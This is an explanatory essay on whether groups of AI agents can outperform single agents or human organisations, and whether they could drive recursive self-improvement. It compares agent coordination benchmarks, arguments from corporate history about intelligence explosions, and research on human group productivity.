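# Can many cheap AI agents together match expert organisations or rapidly improve themselves?

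## What does it mean for a group of AI agents to equal or exceed the sum of its parts?

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI programs, often copies of one model, that work towards a single objective. These groups grew very large in 2026. In September, OpenAI announced that around 10,000 agents running simultaneously for 88 hours had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open questions in mathematics. The technology writer Ramez Naam, who recounts the episode, notes that knowing how many AI researchers somebody ran is different from knowing what the additional ones contributed. This applies to most claims about multi-agent systems.

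A large enough group of cheap AI agents might do the work of an organisation of human experts. It might also do AI research and so help build a better model. Copies of that model would then do more of the research. Whether either is plausible depends on what a group adds to its members. People usually describe this as the whole being more than the sum of its parts, but that phrase covers several different comparisons.

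### Agents, copies and arrangements

An agent is a language model that can use tools and act over many steps towards a goal. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into four components: the model, which does the reasoning; a set of actions, such as searching the web or running code; a memory; and a rule that turns the history into the next action. The model picks an action, the environment returns a result, and the model reads the history with that result added before it picks again. Models read and write text in tokens (short fragments of words), and the number of tokens is a common measure of how much computing an agent has used.

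A trained model is a large file of numbers, so running another copy takes more hardware but no more training. Two copies with the same instructions will often give different answers because a model normally chooses each token partly at random. Each copy also keeps its own history, and their answers differ more as those histories diverge. The copies still share everything they learned in training, including their blind spots.

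Developers connect the copies in a few common ways:

- Independent attempts. Every agent tackles the whole task alone and a fixed rule combines the results. For questions with short answers the usual rule is a majority vote: the most frequent answer wins. Where a verifier exists (a test suite, a proof checker, a scoring program), the rule is to keep the best result.
- Debate. In the typical protocol that *Debate or Vote* (2025) describes, each agent first answers separately. The agents then read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds, and a vote usually settles the matter.
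- An orchestrator with workers. One agent divides the task, hands the parts to other agents and combines what comes back. The orchestrator can catch a worker's mistake before it spreads, but everything has to pass through it.
- Peers with a shared message board. Nobody assigns the work. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, give each agent its own workspace plus a forum where any agent can post or read notes at any time. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, a documentation page for its Antigravity software-development tool, describes a commercial version in which named agents split a task and coordinate on a board while a verifier checks their work.

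Hybrids exist too, such as an orchestrator whose workers can also message each other.

### Compared with what?

The easiest but least informative comparison is between the group and a single attempt by one agent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) points out in *PACE* that a group of *K* agents talking for *T* rounds calls the model roughly *K* × *T* times, while the lone agent calls it once. If the group wins, the cause might be the discussion or just the extra computation, so this comparison can't support any claim about collaboration. It is enough for a customer who wants to know whether a product beats the chatbot they already use, regardless of price.

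Organisational psychologists more often compare a team with its best member. They call it weak synergy when a team beats the average of its members and strong synergy when it matches or beats the strongest one. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, applied the stricter standard to teams of four AI models that discussed each question for four rounds and then voted. On the machine-learning benchmarks, these teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member. This standard is the right test of claims that discussion brings out expertise, or that a mixed team is worth using instead of its strongest model alone. It is less demanding when the members are identical copies, because no copy is better than another on average and beating the best member only means beating a single attempt.

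For copies, the comparison that isolates collaboration is with the same agents working apart on the same budget. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi defines this baseline by who reads what. No agent may read another's output, and the final answer must come from a fixed rule, with no further model call to weigh the results. A majority vote qualifies, and so does one agent that spends the whole budget thinking for longer. The group's advantage over a single attempt then splits into two terms:

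$$p_{\text{group}} - p_{\text{single}} = \underbrace{(p_{\text{group}} - p_{\text{apart}})}_{\text{coordination}} + \underbrace{(p_{\text{apart}} - p_{\text{single}})}_{\text{extra computing}}$$

where *p* is accuracy and *p*<sub>apart</sub> is the best that non-communicating agents could do with the group's budget. Nobody knows that best value exactly. Experimenters put in the best separate method they have tried within that budget, so the measured coordination term is an upper bound.

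Comparing a group with a baseline on "the same budget" also requires choosing which resource to hold equal. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six (reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, number of separate attempts and tool calls) and notes that no comparison can hold all of them equal at once. A group can beat the baseline when both have the same elapsed time but lose when both use the same number of tokens. His rule is that a claim that coordination helped needs a baseline that used at least as much as the group, while a claim that it didn't help needs one that used no more.

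Any claim that AI agents can replace organisations also needs a comparison with human teams, which is nearly independent of the other comparisons. A group of weak agents could far exceed the sum of its parts and still do worse than a competent human department. The shortfall that Pappu and colleagues measured is relative to the AI team's own best member, and a team that scores 40% below an excellent member might still beat every human team in an organisation. They do contrast their results with earlier psychological studies, which found that human teams match their expert once everyone knows who the expert is, but that contrast concerns how well teams use the expertise they have. A fair test of replacement would give both sides the same task and information, and would report time and cost alongside quality.

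### Ten agents and a vote

Suppose that one agent gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, and that different copies err independently. Ten copies each post an answer. They then read one another's posts, talk it over, and settle on whichever answer leads among the first five posts. The group is right when at least three of those five posts are right:

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}\,0.6^{i}\,0.4^{5-i} \approx 0.683$$

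That is about 8 points better than a single attempt, and a press release could truthfully report that ten collaborating agents beat one. Now stop the process before anyone talks and simply count the ten posts, with a coin toss if they split five to five:

$$\sum_{i=6}^{10}\binom{10}{i}\,0.6^{i}\,0.4^{10-i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\binom{10}{5}\,0.6^{5}\,0.4^{5} \approx 0.733$$

The vote is right 73% of the time. Extra attempts raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points, and the conversation then lowered it by about 5.

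Even this makes the conversation look better than it is, because reading other agents' posts uses tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of separate attempts that would use as many tokens as a debate in which each agent reads its peers' latest messages. For *K* agents and *T* rounds, the number is *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*, where *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in an attempt. With ten agents, two rounds and answers as long as the question (*r* = 0.5), the formula gives 65 attempts. A vote among 65 independent attempts would be right about 95% of the time.

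Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which violates the arithmetic's assumption that agents err independently. Ten copies may carry only as much information as, say, three independent agents, and that smaller number is the group's effective team size. If all ten always erred together, the vote would score 60%, the same as a single agent, so there would be no gain for the conversation to lose. The rule for combining answers matters just as much. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten agents is right, known as coverage, is 1 − 0.4<sup>10</sup>, or 99.99%, but high coverage improves the group's performance only if a verifier can pick out the correct answer.

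Real debates can produce results much like those of the toy debate. *Debate or Vote*, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-analysed, included 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark. On average, a single run scored 67.0%, a debate among five agents scored 71.5%, and a vote over those five agents' opening answers scored 74.7%. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three agents debating for three rounds beat one agent but did no better than a vote over nine separate samples.

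A team of agents can also do better than the same number working separately. Wang and colleagues gave agents 12 hours on a machine-learning task that a program scores from 0 to 100. One agent averaged 52.1, the best of ten separate agents averaged 69.1, and a team of ten sharing a forum averaged 79.0. So of the roughly 27 points between one agent and the team, about 17 came from having ten attempts and about 10 from what the agents shared. Teams of ten beat the best of ten separate agents on eight of the 12 tasks. But adding agents did not always help. On the four tasks where they ran single large teams, scores fell as the team grew from 64 to 100 agents, and on two of these a team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 separate agents.

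Agents that are copies of each other can still gain from sharing when they hold different pieces of the evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives an extreme example in which three agents each see one coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1, and must say whether the total is odd. One agent, or two who pool their flips, can only guess, but all three together know the answer. If every agent has read only the same prompt, a message cannot contain evidence that its reader lacks. Over 12 hours, however, agents run experiments whose results the others have not seen. Even without new evidence, a message may save the reader some work, since a model doesn't draw every conclusion that its evidence supports. In theory, these savings can be very large. According to *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025), when each agent may write only a short chain of tokens, agents that pass partial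 results along can solve the odd-or-even problem for long inputs with super-polynomially fewer agents than a majority vote needs for a perfect score.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose that a group is more than the sum of its parts only if its members jointly provide information about the outcome that no member provides alone. Perfectly synchronised clones would not qualify, because they supply only redundant information. This definition is clearer than most, but it does not measure success. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, ran a guessing game with groups of ten agents. Groups without special instructions showed strong synergy, meaning they had much of this joint information, but little alignment on the goal. Synergy predicted good results only in combination with alignment.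 For judging what agent groups can accomplish, the score of separate agents on an equal budget is a more useful baseline, and "the sum of its parts" should refer to that score.

### Sooner, harder, or self-improving

People who say that large groups of AI agents are powerful may mean that the group finishes work sooner, that it solves problems no member could solve alone, or that it improves the AI its members run on. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

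Finishing sooner means reaching a given result in less time. The speedup is limited by the task's serial depth, the chain of steps that must follow one another however many workers there are. Solving harder problems means getting results that the separate agents could not reach even with unlimited time, so the test is to let them run until they stop improving and see whether the group still gets further. The machine-learning task above gives a small example. Doubling a lone agent's session from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7, so the team's 79.0 is hard to explain by speed alone. The Navier–Stokes result is much less clear. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on multi-agent systems, was unwilling to give the multi-agent approach even 10% of the credit. He credited the underlying model and said he had no evidence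 that the run had needed 10,000 agents.

The self-improvement claim is that agents can run experiments that help make the next model smarter, even though the agents themselves do not get smarter. Understanding AI notes that faster research can lead to more capable models in this way. If the next model then does more of the research, that is recursive self-improvement, and if each round of progress also comes faster than the last, it is an intelligence explosion. Establishing either requires measuring how much faster AI research goes with the agents than with the human staff alone, including the time spent waiting for experiments to finish, and whether the gain lasts as further improvements get harder to find. A benchmark score cannot show this. Brown did not expect a hundredfold speed-up of AI research any time soon, though he did not rule out a threefold one.

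The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction between three kinds of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* entry uses his definition of the first kind, a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. The EA Forum describes a collective superintelligence as many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. Its *Quality superintelligence* entry defines the third kind as a system that is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent.

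Katja Grace's reading-group notes on the chapter, *Superintelligence 5*, list three disadvantages of collective superintelligence compared with speed. The task has to split into parallel parts, communication between the parts takes effort, and no single part gets done any faster. Someone who thinks ten times as fast finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching separately find it only a little sooner than one would. Grace summarises Bostrom as saying that the three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach (what each can do now) but share the same indirect reach, since any of them could eventually build the others. The self-improvement claim depends on indirect reach, because a group that is only collectively superior might still do the research that produces a qualitatively better mind.

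Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave the best-known picture of where this leads in *Machines of Loving Grace*. His "country of geniuses in a datacenter" combines all three forms. The model he imagined is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person working remotely can do, and works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people would. Amodei returned to the idea in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, and Fortune (2026) reported his view that such systems might arrive within one to two years.

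Amodei rejects the idea that the country of geniuses would transform the world in seconds or days. He expects it to be limited by the pace of physical experiments, missing data, chaotic systems that nobody can predict, laws and human institutions, and physics. Many experiments have to be run in sequence, so a large project may have a minimum duration that more intelligence can't shorten.

Because his geniuses are individually brilliant, fast and numerous, their success would be little evidence of what numbers alone can do. Naam likewise calls the intelligence of each mind a crucial part of the premise. The narrower question here is how much of that success more agents and better organisation could achieve if each agent remained only as good as a cheap model.

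Corporations are the closest existing thing to that experiment. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI safety to newcomers, describes them as strong examples of collective intelligence that have neither of the other two forms. They can design every part of a smartphone because the work splits into pieces that one person can handle. But no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have found general relativity. Corporations also haven't improved themselves at an accelerating rate, despite their size, and sceptics of an AI intelligence explosion often start from that fact.

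## Why do firms and bureaucracies not improve themselves explosively, and what is that said to show about AI?

The statistician I. J. Good made the best-known case for an intelligence explosion in 1965. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual activities could design an even better machine, and so on. But his reasoning works almost as well for companies. Designing a company is also an intellectual activity, and large companies do many things that no individual can. If such a company could always design a better one, companies should have started improving explosively long ago.

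### The argument from organisations

Most of the premises appeared in a 2012 forum post that answered a chapter by Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) on the prospect of an intelligence explosion. Its author drew a different moral from them, which was that the world already contains many superhuman and possibly unfriendly intelligences, namely organisations. The observation that organisations haven't exploded turns the same premises into an argument about AI:

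1. Organisations consist of generally intelligent members.
2. Large organisations outperform any individual at many intellectual tasks.
3. Organisations can redesign themselves, since they can change their structure, methods and staff.
4. They have reason to do so, because a better-organised firm earns more and outlasts its rivals.
5. No organisation has improved itself without limit, or at an ever-increasing rate.
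6. So superhuman ability, combined with the power and the motive to redesign oneself, does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. A group of human-level AI agents with those properties need not produce one either.

A member of the 2014 online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* pointed out that consulting firms are a good test case, because their whole business is studying how organisations work. A firm with a thousand analysts can hire a thousand more, rewrite its methods, rearrange its teams and pay bonuses for good ideas, but it can't make each analyst cleverer. Consulting firms have had decades to apply their advice to themselves, and none has improved itself explosively.

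Katja Grace, who ran the reading group, observed that the standard arguments for an explosion don't seem to depend on the system being software, so they appear to apply to organisations too. She thought it was reasonable to expect AI, but not companies, to improve itself explosively, but said that anyone who holds this view needs to explain the difference. She didn't think such explanations were hard to find. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, remarks that one argument for AI risk also appears to apply to corporations.

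Organisations are a counterexample only to the general claim that anything smarter than a person and able to redesign itself will improve explosively. They are evidence about AI agents only if whatever holds organisations back would also hold agents back, so most of the disagreement is about what holds organisations back.

### Breadth without much depth or speed

The most detailed reply is Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a page by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He accepts that organisations outperform individuals, but only at tasks that split into many parallel parts. Boeing, for example, can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to win at Go in 2010, it probably wouldn't have played far above the level of its strongest player, and it would have lost to the world champion. Yudkowsky also cites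 the chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a team made up of the rest of the world. He thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design. In his view, companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee, and often seem worse than their chief executive.

This isn't strong evidence by itself. The Microsoft case is a thought experiment, and the chess match was a single game. But a simple model of the consulting firm gives a similar picture. Suppose a client needs one good strategy, and the quality of an analyst's proposal follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If the analysts work independently and the firm picks the best proposal, its expected quality is:

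- 123 with ten analysts
- 138 with a hundred
- 149 with a thousand
- 158 with ten thousand

Each tenfold increase in staff helps the firm less than the one before. The model also overstates the firm's gains, because analysts with the same training tend to have the same ideas.

It also generously assumes that the partners who run the firm can recognise the best proposal. If their judgement of each proposal instead contains random error as large as the spread among the proposals, the expected quality of their pick from a thousand drops from 149 to 134. A faultless judge could get that from only about 55 proposals. Hiring more analysts doesn't help if every judge misjudges an idea in the same way. For example, a committee of human masters would probably have rejected a move that Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert commentators at first thought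 the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be crucial to winning the game.

The firm does gain breadth. It can put a tax lawyer, a logistics expert and a statistician on the same project, and together they know more than any one person could. But on any question that one person has to think through, the team is roughly as good as the member who understands it best. AISafety.info's example of the ten thousand physicists relies on the same distinction.

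A reader commenting on the AISafety.info article disputes that this limit is fundamental. The reader distinguishes minds that merely work in parallel from minds whose work is organised, and suggests that clever enough organisation could let many human-level minds jointly emulate a greater one. This is correct in principle, because people with pencils can carry out any computation, but it would be extremely slow. A language model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) does roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications for each token it writes. If 100,000 clerks each did one of these every ten seconds, day and night, they would need nearly eight months to produce a single token. The depth that an organisation can reach in practice therefore depends partly on how fast its members work, so software may not face the same limit as humans.

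Yudkowsky notes on Arbital that organisations also have no basic speed advantage over their members, because speed does not parallelise. A thousand analysts working on separate reports complete a thousand times as much work per month as one analyst (throughput), but each report takes no less time from start to finish (latency).

Organisations often respond more slowly as they grow. Grace's example in *Superintelligence 5* is someone stealing chewing gum from Target, the American retail chain. An employee can try to stop the thief, but no faster than anyone else could, and the rest of the company doesn't help them think at that moment. Target's collective intelligence went into the procedures and incentives that put the employee there, which may have taken months or years to develop.

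### Why redesign does not snowball

Even a broad and slow intelligence could improve itself at an accelerating rate if each improvement made the next one large enough. Suppose the consulting firm's first reorganisation raises its output by 10 points, and each later one builds on the last but adds only 80% as much as the one before. The firm then improves itself recursively, but its total gain levels off at 50 points instead of growing explosively.

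Organisations do improve themselves in this sense. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports an example that the economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research gave in a November 2025 talk. Under the Kaizen system, Japanese factories after the Second World War gave line workers carefully chosen information about the wider production process, which helped them improve their own steps. Weyl added that nobody can teach every line worker everything about making a car, so managers have to bet on which information matters most. This limit on what workers can be taught would also limit how far such a system could improve itself.

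Yudkowsky argues that the gains stay modest mainly because a corporation's intelligence consists almost entirely of people, and it can't improve the basic algorithms their brains run. Attempts at something similar, he says, tend to bog the company down in bureaucracy and internal rules. In the consulting firm, management can rewrite the working methods, but most of the firm's intelligence lies in a thousand brains that it can't rewrite. An AI that could rewrite its own algorithms would be working at a more basic level, where he expects much larger returns.

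However, companies have computers as well as people, and they can improve the computers. The chip industry is probably the closest thing to an organisational feedback loop of the kind Good had in mind, since engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's chips. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that computing per dollar has grown by about 1.5 times a year over six decades. That growth is fast, but its rate has been roughly constant, so sceptics can fairly count this as a loop that ran for sixty years without accelerating. The natural response is that the loop still needed human engineers, whose brains didn't get faster as the chips did. Nobody has yet run the loop without them for long enough to settle the question.

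Other explanations concern motive. Arbital says corporations show little interest in fundamental cognitive self-improvement. Very few have set up internal prediction markets, where staff bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time. Yudkowsky suspects this is because the forecasts often embarrass overconfident managers. Executives also bear personal risks for decisions that mostly benefit the company. In the consulting firm, a partner whose department would disappear under a better structure has good reason to oppose it. If the new structure is adopted and works, the people who understand it can demand higher pay or leave to start a rival firm. So the premise that organisations have reason to improve themselves is true of the owners, but much less so of many of the people who would have to make the improvements.

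Firms also lose information. The essay *The UFAI among us* ("UFAI" stands for unfriendly AI) treats corporations as AI systems made up of people. It describes them as good at passing information down a hierarchy, poor at passing it up, and even worse at adding up small correlations. If forty analysts each notice a faint sign that a method is failing, quite possibly no one in the firm will put the signs together.

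A firm can't copy itself exactly either. Franchising works for some businesses, but the clearest examples are simple and standardised ones such as fast food. A consulting firm that opens a new office has to recruit and train new people, and much of what made the old office good exists only in the heads of those who stayed there. This matters because improvements accumulate only if the next version reliably inherits them.

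Finally, the remaining problems get harder. A physicist commenting on *Superintelligence 5* described this in research on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The early experiments were simple enough that many people could have done them. Some years later, the clearest route to a publishable paper was to stack layers of graphene and boron nitride, attach wires at exact positions and destroy the material underneath, while keeping every surface clean and smooth. The physicist had done one of the early experiments but could never again do one that simple in the same sub-field.

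### Are organisations already superintelligent?

Weyl said in his talk that superintelligence has already existed for thousands of years, because corporations, democracies, religions and cultures all have capabilities that individual humans lack. He cares less about whether a system completes tasks in a human-like way than about whether it monitors its own functioning and responds to new information by some internal logic.

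On that usage, the claim that organisations outperform individuals is close to true by definition. It doesn't follow that organisations are superintelligent in the sense that an explosion would require. Bostrom includes networks and organisations among the possible routes to superintelligence, as *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* notes, but he defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A company that is only as good at strategy as its best strategist doesn't meet that definition. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar. They informally describe superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans, and include large collectives of AI agents among the ways to reach it.

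Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, challenge the argument from organisations more directly. They argue that intelligence has already exploded several times, each time through the emergence of a new social unit of thinking rather than an upgrade to individual brains. Language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any member could. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy. They expect the next explosion to come from billions of people interacting with even more AI agents, and think developers should put as much effort into building institutions for agents as into the agents themselves.

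If this is right, explosive improvement may be easier to find in the economy as a whole than in a single firm, because markets close badly run firms and rivals copy well-run ones. A participant in the 2014 reading group similarly suggested that culture and the market design corporations and are smarter than any corporation. I would be cautious about drawing conclusions for AI timelines from this history, because the essay is an interpretation of the past that doesn't measure how fast anything improved, and developments such as writing and law took centuries or longer.

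The argument's phrase "without limit" needs scrutiny, because no physical system improves without limit. Genewein and colleagues note that self-reinforcing growth in finite systems typically meets frictions that flatten it into an S-shaped curve, and that nobody knows at what point those frictions would set in for automated AI research. An AI system that became a thousand times more capable in a year and then stopped improving would be consistent with the history of organisations, but most people would still call that an intelligence explosion.

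### What depends on the staff being human

The premises that organisations have intelligent members and outperform individuals could hold for any group, although how far agent groups outperform single agents is an empirical matter. The premises about redesign and motive depend heavily on who the members are. The failure to explode is an observation about human organisations, and it carries over only as far as its causes do:

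| What holds a firm back | Does it apply to a group of AI agents? |
|---|---|
| Management can't improve its members' minds | Yes, until someone trains a better model |
| Members think at human speed | No, though experiments and training runs still take time |
| Members have careers and interests of their own | Less clearly; it depends on how developers train the agents |
| Copying loses know-how | No, for anything stored in the model or in files |
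| Members share what they know by talking and writing | Largely yes, for agents that exchange text |
| Somebody has to recognise the best idea | Yes, except where a verifier exists |
| Some steps have to wait for others | Yes |
| Later improvements are harder to find | Yes |

Yudkowsky's reply applies less well to today's agent groups than to the AI he had in mind. Arbital compares corporations with a hypothetical superintelligence that optimises its own algorithms, thinks much faster than people, enlarges a single mind instead of hiring more minds that must communicate, and adds perfectly cooperative copies of itself. A thousand copies of a fixed model have only some of these advantages. During a project, they are in much the same position as the consulting firm. They can add more copies, rewrite their instructions and reorganise, but they can't make the underlying model more capable. The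 comparison also assumes perfect cooperation, but copies with identical training can still get in each other's way.

Falling costs do distinguish AI agents from human organisations. Genewein and colleagues estimate that, if current trends in hardware and software efficiency continue, the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. A consulting firm whose wage bill fell that quickly could expand enormously without reorganising. But cheaper staff would mostly let it do more work on a wider range of subjects, and the expected quality of its best proposal would still rise only slowly as it added analysts. Falling computing costs also count as self-improvement only to the extent that the AI agents cause them.

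A larger difference from firms is that AI agents can help to train their successor. If they succeed, a cleverer model can replace every agent at once, which no consulting firm can do with its analysts. This gets around the obstacle Yudkowsky considers most important, but research still gets harder as it progresses. An explosion would require each generation's ability to find improvements to grow faster than the difficulty of finding them.

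## What happens to human groups as they grow?

As human groups grow, they usually produce more in total but less per member. The psychologist Ivan Steiner attributed the drop in output per member to process loss, the gap between what a group's members could produce in total and what the group actually produces. The size of this loss depends on the task and on how the group divides the work. On some tasks, a group does better than the same people working separately.

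### Lost effort and lost coordination

The oldest measurements come from Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who worked in the 1880s. *Ringelmann rediscovered* (Kravitz and Martin, 1986) reports that he mainly wanted to compare ways of pushing and pulling a load, and that group size was a secondary interest. *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latane, Williams and Harkins, 1979) gives his best-known figures. People pulling a rope alone averaged 63 kg of force, three together pulled 160 kg, and eight together pulled 248 kg. Pairs reached 93% of the sum of their solo pulls, trios 85% and groups of eight only 49%. Going from three people to eight added about 18 kg per extra person, less than a third of what one person pulled alone.

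Steiner noticed a pattern in these losses. Each pair of pullers is a link where timing or direction can go wrong. Two people have one link, three have three, and eight have 28. In Ringelmann's figures, each link costs the group between 0.14 and 0.15 of one person's pull. If that held at every size, a group of *n* people would produce

$$n - 0.146\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

solo pulls. This peaks at seven people and falls to nothing at about fifteen.

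Later measurements didn't follow this formula. Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann Effect*, tested 17 groups of six students on a rope with fixed footrests and an electronic gauge. Pairs pulled at 91% of their solo average and trios at 82%. Groups of six pulled at 78%, while the formula predicts about 64%. The better apparatus may have prevented some of the slipping and mistimed pulling in Ringelmann's groups.

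Ingham and colleagues then separated lost effort from lost coordination. They blindfolded 36 students, who each believed that up to five others were pulling behind them. The others were actors who only grunted and swayed the rope. Each student pulled alone and had no one to coordinate with, yet they pulled at only 85% of their solo strength with two supposed partners and 86% with five. So reduced effort could explain most of the loss in the real groups, although Ringelmann had mainly blamed coordination.

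Latane and colleagues saw another possible explanation. Students who pulled alone knew that the rest of the group was watching, and might have tried harder for the audience. In their own experiment, which used shouting because it needs less cumbersome equipment than rope pulling, Latane and colleagues kept the audience the same size throughout. Everyone wore blindfolds and headphones that played loud noise, so nobody could tell who else was shouting. The table shows sound per person as a share of what people produced alone, and the points lost to each cause:

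| Group size | Real group | Believed group, really alone | Lost effort | Lost coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66% | 82% | 18 points | 16 points |
| 6 | 36% | 74% | 26 points | 38 points |

Each cause accounts for roughly half the loss, but coordination accounts for a larger share in the bigger groups. This split applies only to shouting, where sound waves partly cancel and people face different directions.

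Latane and colleagues called the lost effort social loafing. One explanation they give is that members have less incentive to work hard when nobody can tell who contributed what and they share the reward equally, because each gets back only 1/*n* of the value of their own extra effort. Making individual contributions visible should then reduce loafing. Shepperd's review of later research lists similar drops in effort in clapping, cheering and relay swimming. But large collective enterprises can avoid or at least outweigh the problem. Latane and colleagues point out that in 1963 Israel's communal farms got 21% more milk per cow than the rest of the country's herds, although that comparison doesn't isolate effort from equipment or skill.

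*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) adapts Ringelmann's measure to groups of AI agents.

### Communication links and modules

Steiner's count of links also underlies the best-known rule about software teams. Fred Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need teaching from the people who are already doing the work, and each of them is one more person to keep informed. If everyone has to talk to everyone else, the number of links is *n*(*n* − 1)/2:

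- 5 people have 10 links
- 50 people have 1,225
- 500 people have 124,750

If each pair of people in a group needs to talk for ten minutes a week, each member of a team of five spends 40 minutes a week talking. In a group of 50, each person spends just over eight hours, a full working day. In a group of 500, each person would need 83 hours, which would leave no time for other work.

Dividing the work into modules avoids most of this. The 500 people can work in 100 teams of five, each with a leader. The team leaders meet in groups of five, the leaders of those groups also meet in fives, and the four leaders of those groups meet at the top. This leaves only 1,246 links, about 1% of the original number and roughly as many as 50 people had when they all talked to each other. Even the people at the top have only 15 conversations a week, which take two and a half hours in total.

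A modular organisation works when people in different teams rarely need each other's details. Someone designing a car's seats needs to know where the floor bolts are, but not how the engine's valves work. If the bolts keep moving, the seat designers have to talk to the floor team, and redrawing the organisation chart won't help. So the organisation needs somebody who understands the whole product well enough to choose the boundaries, and those boundaries have to stay fixed long enough to be useful.

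### What the records of software projects show

Open-source software allows a larger test, because the website GitHub records who changed which line of code and when. Using these records, Scholtes and colleagues found that output grew less than proportionally with team size in all 58 large projects they studied, but Sornette and colleagues found that it grew more than proportionally in 104 of 164 projects. Maillart and Sornette argued in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) that both could be right, since most of their projects had fewer than 50 contributors and all of Scholtes's had more.

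Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, checked this by applying each team's method to the other's data. Scholtes's method still found less-than-proportional growth in 130 of 159 of the mostly small projects. Sornette's method found more-than-proportional growth in 55 of the 58 large ones. The method therefore mattered more than the choice of projects, and Gut and Goldman identified a bias in each:

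- Sornette's team averaged only the statistically significant results, which tended to leave out periods when output barely rose with team size.
- Scholtes's team included each project's first days, when a founder may upload code written long before. This makes very small teams look extremely productive.

With both corrections applied and the two sets of projects pooled, the methods still disagreed in nearly half of the projects, down from almost all, about whether growth was more than proportional.

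The best evidence probably comes from *Big Data = Big Insights?* by Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, including Scholtes (2022). They sampled 201 projects with teams of 2 to 1,711 people, chosen to cover the whole range of sizes, and removed the largest and smallest code changes. With the pattern of collaboration held constant, each doubling of team size was associated with 22% to 30% less output per member. That means doubling the team raises total output by 40% to 56%, and going from 5 developers to 500 multiplies it by about 9 to 19. Economists describe diminishing returns to adding researchers in a similar way, using an exponent called λ. In *Oops!... I did it again*, Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025) repeated a GitHub study on ten projects with four data-extraction tools, and found the negative link between team size and productivity with all four.

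These numbers don't show how much productivity falls when an office adds a colleague. Gote and colleagues measured how much code people changed, and a large change can be less valuable than a small one. They also counted everyone who had contributed within a 42-week window as a team member. Popular projects attract many people who fix one bug and leave, which lowers the average even if nobody slows anyone else down. Team size alone explained less than 15% of the variation in productivity. Lavazza and colleagues, whose work Gut and Goldman review, mostly found no statistically clear economies or diseconomies of scale in commercial data.

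The records do fit the argument for modules. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) reports that the strength of the decline in Scholtes's projects was related to how much denser the network of people editing each other's code became as the team grew. Gote and colleagues found that teams that did more editing of other people's code were less productive. Murić and colleagues found that, in projects with fewer than 20 contributors, output grew faster than team size and teams did better when a few developers did most of the work. Gut and Goldman compare this to Brooks's idea of a surgical team, in which a few specialists write most of the code and everyone else supports them.

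### When groups gain

In rope pulling, perfect teamwork can only equal the sum of the members' efforts. Groups can do better than that on problems where members can combine ideas and catch errors. Laughlin and colleagues (2006), in *Groups Perform Better Than the Best Individuals on Letters-to-Numbers Problems*, gave students a code in which ten letters stood for the digits 0 to 9. They could propose sums written in letters, see the answers in letters, and then guess what a letter stood for. Groups of three, four or five cracked the code in fewer rounds than the best of the same number of people working alone. Pairs only matched the better of two individuals, and groups of five did no better than groups of three. Comparing a group with the best of the same number of individuals is close to the sum-of-parts comparison used for AI agents. Human groups of three or more passed this test, but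 on a puzzle whose answers anyone could check.

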